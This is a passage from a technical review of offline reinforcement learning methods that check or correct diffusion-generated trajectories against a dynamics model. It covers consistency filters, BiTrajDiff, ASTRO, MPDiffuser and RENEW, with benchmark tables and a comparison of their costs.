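This filter can catch errors that a dynamics test misses. In the room divided by a wall, a path that goes through the wall at 0.8 metres per step has zero deviation throughout. If the wall is more than 0.8 metres thick, at least one state on the path lies inside it, where no robot has been. The filter would remove the path if its anomaly score were high enough. If the wall is thinner, the path can step from one side to the other, and both tests may accept it.

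The distance filter ignores the actions and the order of the states. In the corridor, it would accept a jump from cell 1 to cell 4 if both cells appear often in the data. It would also accept two correct states with the wrong action between them. The paper notes that mismatches from the inverse model accumulate and harm learning when value targets span many steps. A forward dynamics test checks for these mismatches.

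Filtering by distance also favours trajectories through familiar states, although the purpose of generating data is often to cross unfamiliar ones. In the paper's illustration, two rooms share a doorway that no recorded trajectory passes through. Many recorded states lie close to the doorway, so a trajectory through it contains few unusual states, whereas a trajectory across a wide gap in the data would contain many more.

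The paper compares the complete method with DiffStitch and SER, the diffusion method that generates single transitions. The scores are averages over nine locomotion datasets and six mazes.

| Tasks and learner | Recorded data only | SER | DiffStitch | BiTrajDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, IQL | 79.1 | 82.2 | 79.9 | 85.5 |
| Locomotion, TD3+BC | 75.1 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 83.5 |
| Mazes, IQL | 51.2 | 64.0 | 50.0 | 69.7 |
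| Mazes, TD3+BC | 34.5 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 45.6 |

DiffStitch gained only 0.8 points on locomotion with IQL here, compared with 4.3 in its own paper. BiTrajDiff's lead also reflects its two-way generation and selection by return. In a separate test of the filters, published as learning curves, training was very unstable without a filter. The distance filter steadied it, and selecting by return then raised the scores.

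### Feeding the gap back to the planner

A filter uses the dynamics model only after the generator has finished. ASTRO, from a different team than MOPO's, uses it during generation to compare the planned states with those that the planned actions would lead to. The *rollout deviation* is

‖planned states − predicted states‖²

The planner starts from random noise. At each denoising pass, it receives the deviation of its current actions and adjusts those actions. Yu and colleagues also train the planner with a penalty that applies only when its actions produce a larger deviation than the recorded actions do. Actions whose deviation is no larger receive no penalty, even if the dynamics model predicts them imperfectly.

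ASTRO was tested on OGBench, a benchmark with sparse rewards and, in its locomotion tasks, short recorded fragments that a learner must connect. The learners were IQL and flow Q-learning (FQL), which can represent more varied action choices than IQL. The table gives averages over eight OGBench tasks and six D4RL AntMaze tasks, with eight seeds per task.

| Tasks and learner | Recorded data only | SER | DiffStitch | ASTRO |
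|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench, IQL | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.9 | 30.3 |
| OGBench, FQL | 37.0 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 48.2 |
| AntMaze, IQL | 57.3 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| AntMaze, FQL | 78.2 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 88.6 |

Across both learners, ASTRO raised the OGBench average by 9.7 points (32.7%), compared with 1.3 points (4.5%) for DiffStitch. The gap was narrower on AntMaze with IQL, where ASTRO gained 13.1 points and DiffStitch gained 8.0. These comparisons depend on how each team runs competing methods. In the BiTrajDiff experiments, which cover three AntMaze tasks, DiffStitch lowered IQL's average from 47.4 to 45.8.

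An ablation on four OGBench tasks suggests where ASTRO's gain comes from. FQL averaged 18.6 on the recorded data and 36.8 with the full ASTRO method. Without the deviation feedback, it averaged 31.8, so the feedback accounts for about a quarter of the gain. Choosing destinations by straight-line distance instead of estimated travel time reduced the average to 25.9. Planning the states before inferring the actions, as DiffStitch does, reduced it to 22.2.

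On a large AntMaze task, the rate of dynamics violations was 17.4% when an inverse model supplied the actions, 12.3% with ASTRO's planner but no feedback, and 5.3% with the full method. The published ablation doesn't include a version that discards the violating trajectories, so it doesn't show whether correcting trajectories produces better training data than discarding them.

### Alternating between planning and dynamics

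Balim, Li and Du (2026), in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making*, use two diffusion models that take turns. Their method, MPDiffuser, begins each denoising pass with a dynamics model, which adjusts the states to fit the current actions. A planner then adjusts states and actions together to suit the task. The aim is to sample each trajectory τ with a probability proportional to

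p_planner(τ) × p_dynamics(τ)^λ

where λ sets the weight of the dynamics. A consistency filter also reweights the generator's output, but its weights are 1 for an accepted trajectory and 0 for a rejected one. It can't move a nearly correct trajectory to a correct one and has to wait until the generator produces another.

Balim and colleagues tested the effect of this difference with a simulated robot arm that had to carry a block to a target. They trained the planner on 1,000 expert demonstrations and added trajectories of random actions to the dynamics model's training data. MPDiffuser succeeded in 75% of attempts without the random trajectories and 86% with 10,000 of them.

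Balim and colleagues ran the same test with D-MPC, which uses its dynamics model only to select among finished plans. Its success rate was 60% both with no extra data and with 10,000 random trajectories, and ranged from 53% to 68% for amounts in between. They explain that a better dynamics model improves D-MPC's choice of plan but not the plans it chooses from.

This test concerned planning, not training data. A planner must choose from a fixed number of candidates before it acts, whereas a data generator can discard thousands of trajectories and generate more. Better dynamics data could therefore help a consistency filter more than it helped D-MPC, as long as the generator sometimes produces good trajectories where they are needed.

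Another experiment shows why correcting trajectories before ranking them can matter. The task was to balance a pendulum without exceeding a speed limit. The system generated several plans and carried out the one with the highest predicted return among those expected to stay within the limit.

| Plans to choose from | 1 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, success rate | 62% | 91% | 66% |
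| MPDiffuser, success rate | 69% | 93% | 91% |

With more plans, the planner alone was more likely to produce an impossible one that looked excellent, and the ranking then selected it.

Correction can also push trajectories too far towards the data the dynamics model was trained on. Balim and colleagues combined a Hopper planner trained on medium-expert data with a dynamics model trained on medium-replay data. This combination scored 70.3, compared with 98.2 when both models were trained on medium-replay and 109.9 when both were trained on medium-expert. The replay data contained few examples of fast expert movement, and the dynamics model apparently altered good trajectories to resemble slower ones.

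### Repairing the model

All these methods leave the dynamics model unchanged. RENEW changes it, using judgements about which of two predicted transitions is more physically realistic. The judgements have to be about realism because someone asked which trajectory does the task better might prefer one that takes a shortcut through a wall.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the model's own probabilities to predict each judgement. Let ℓ(σ) be the sum of log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) over a trajectory segment σ. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment σ to segment σ′ is

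1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ)))

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to a robot passing through a wall and 0.2 to the robot stopping. It then predicts only a 20% chance that a person will call stopping more realistic. If the person does choose stopping, training raises the probability of stopping relative to passing through.

RENEW collects labels mainly on states where the members of an ensemble disagree. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 labels collected this way raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while 1,600 labels on uniformly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In 20 × 20 mazes, the share rose from 87.9% before training to 94.9% with RENEW and 93.2% with uniformly chosen states.

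Bhamidipaty and colleagues took their labels from a program that knew the true dynamics, whereas human labellers would make mistakes. They measured the accuracy and uncertainty of the repaired models but not the returns of policies trained with them. The method suits obvious errors, such as passing through a wall, better than subtle ones, such as slightly wrong joint speeds in HalfCheetah.

Training a model from scratch on preferences also takes a lot of labelling. Without targeted questions, it took a million labels to reach an accuracy comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. At five seconds per label, a million labels would take 58 days of continuous work, while the 1,600 labels for a repair would take a little over two hours.

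Unlike the other methods, RENEW uses information from outside the dataset, so it could correct an error that the generator and checking model share. But if all ensemble members predict free movement through the wall, they disagree little there, and RENEW will rarely select those states for queries. Including some queries about randomly chosen states, or states with a known obstacle, would help find such errors.

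### What each approach costs

The approaches differ most in how they treat a true step that is missing from the dataset, such as the robot's move from cell 2 to cell 3.

| Approach | Main extra cost | What has to be accurate | Effect on a true but doubtful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency filter | Rejected trajectories | The checking model's prediction | Removes the trajectory if the deviation is too large |
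| MOPO | An ensemble and a tuned λ | The size of the uncertainty | Keeps the step at a lower reward |
| MOReL | An ensemble and a tuned threshold | Which steps exceed the threshold | Makes the step a dead end |
| TATU | An ensemble and a tuned threshold | The total uncertainty | Keeps the step until the total is too high |
| BiTrajDiff's distance filter | Rejected trajectories | The measure of unfamiliarity | Makes rejection more likely |
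| ASTRO and MPDiffuser | A dynamics model in every denoising pass | The dynamics model's predictions | May change the step to fit the model |
| RENEW | Human labels | The choice of questions | Can make the model more accurate there |

MOPO loses the least in this example. The route from cell 1 to the dock earns 0.73. Its second move is the doubtful step, so a penalty p lowers the return to 0.73 − 0.9p, which is still better than staying put if p is below 0.81. MOReL removes the route once the disagreement passes the threshold.

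MOPO also places the strictest requirement on its uncertainty estimate, which must be on the right scale relative to the reward. MOReL only requires the estimate to separate reliable steps from unreliable ones. The consistency filter doesn't need an uncertainty estimate, but it needs accurate predictions in regions where data is sparse and uncertainty estimates tend to fail.

Correcting trajectories can take less computing time than discarding them. MPDiffuser took 0.58 seconds per action on one graphics processor, about twice as long as its planner alone. A filter that accepts 30% of trajectories needs an average of 3.3 attempts for each one it keeps. If correction doubles the time per trajectory and makes nearly all of them usable, it takes less time than a filter that rejects more than half.

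ASTRO and MPDiffuser adjust trajectories to fit their dynamics models, even where those models are wrong. A small deviation from the same model afterwards is therefore weak evidence that a trajectory is possible. Filtering corrected trajectories would need a separate checking model, preferably one trained on different data.
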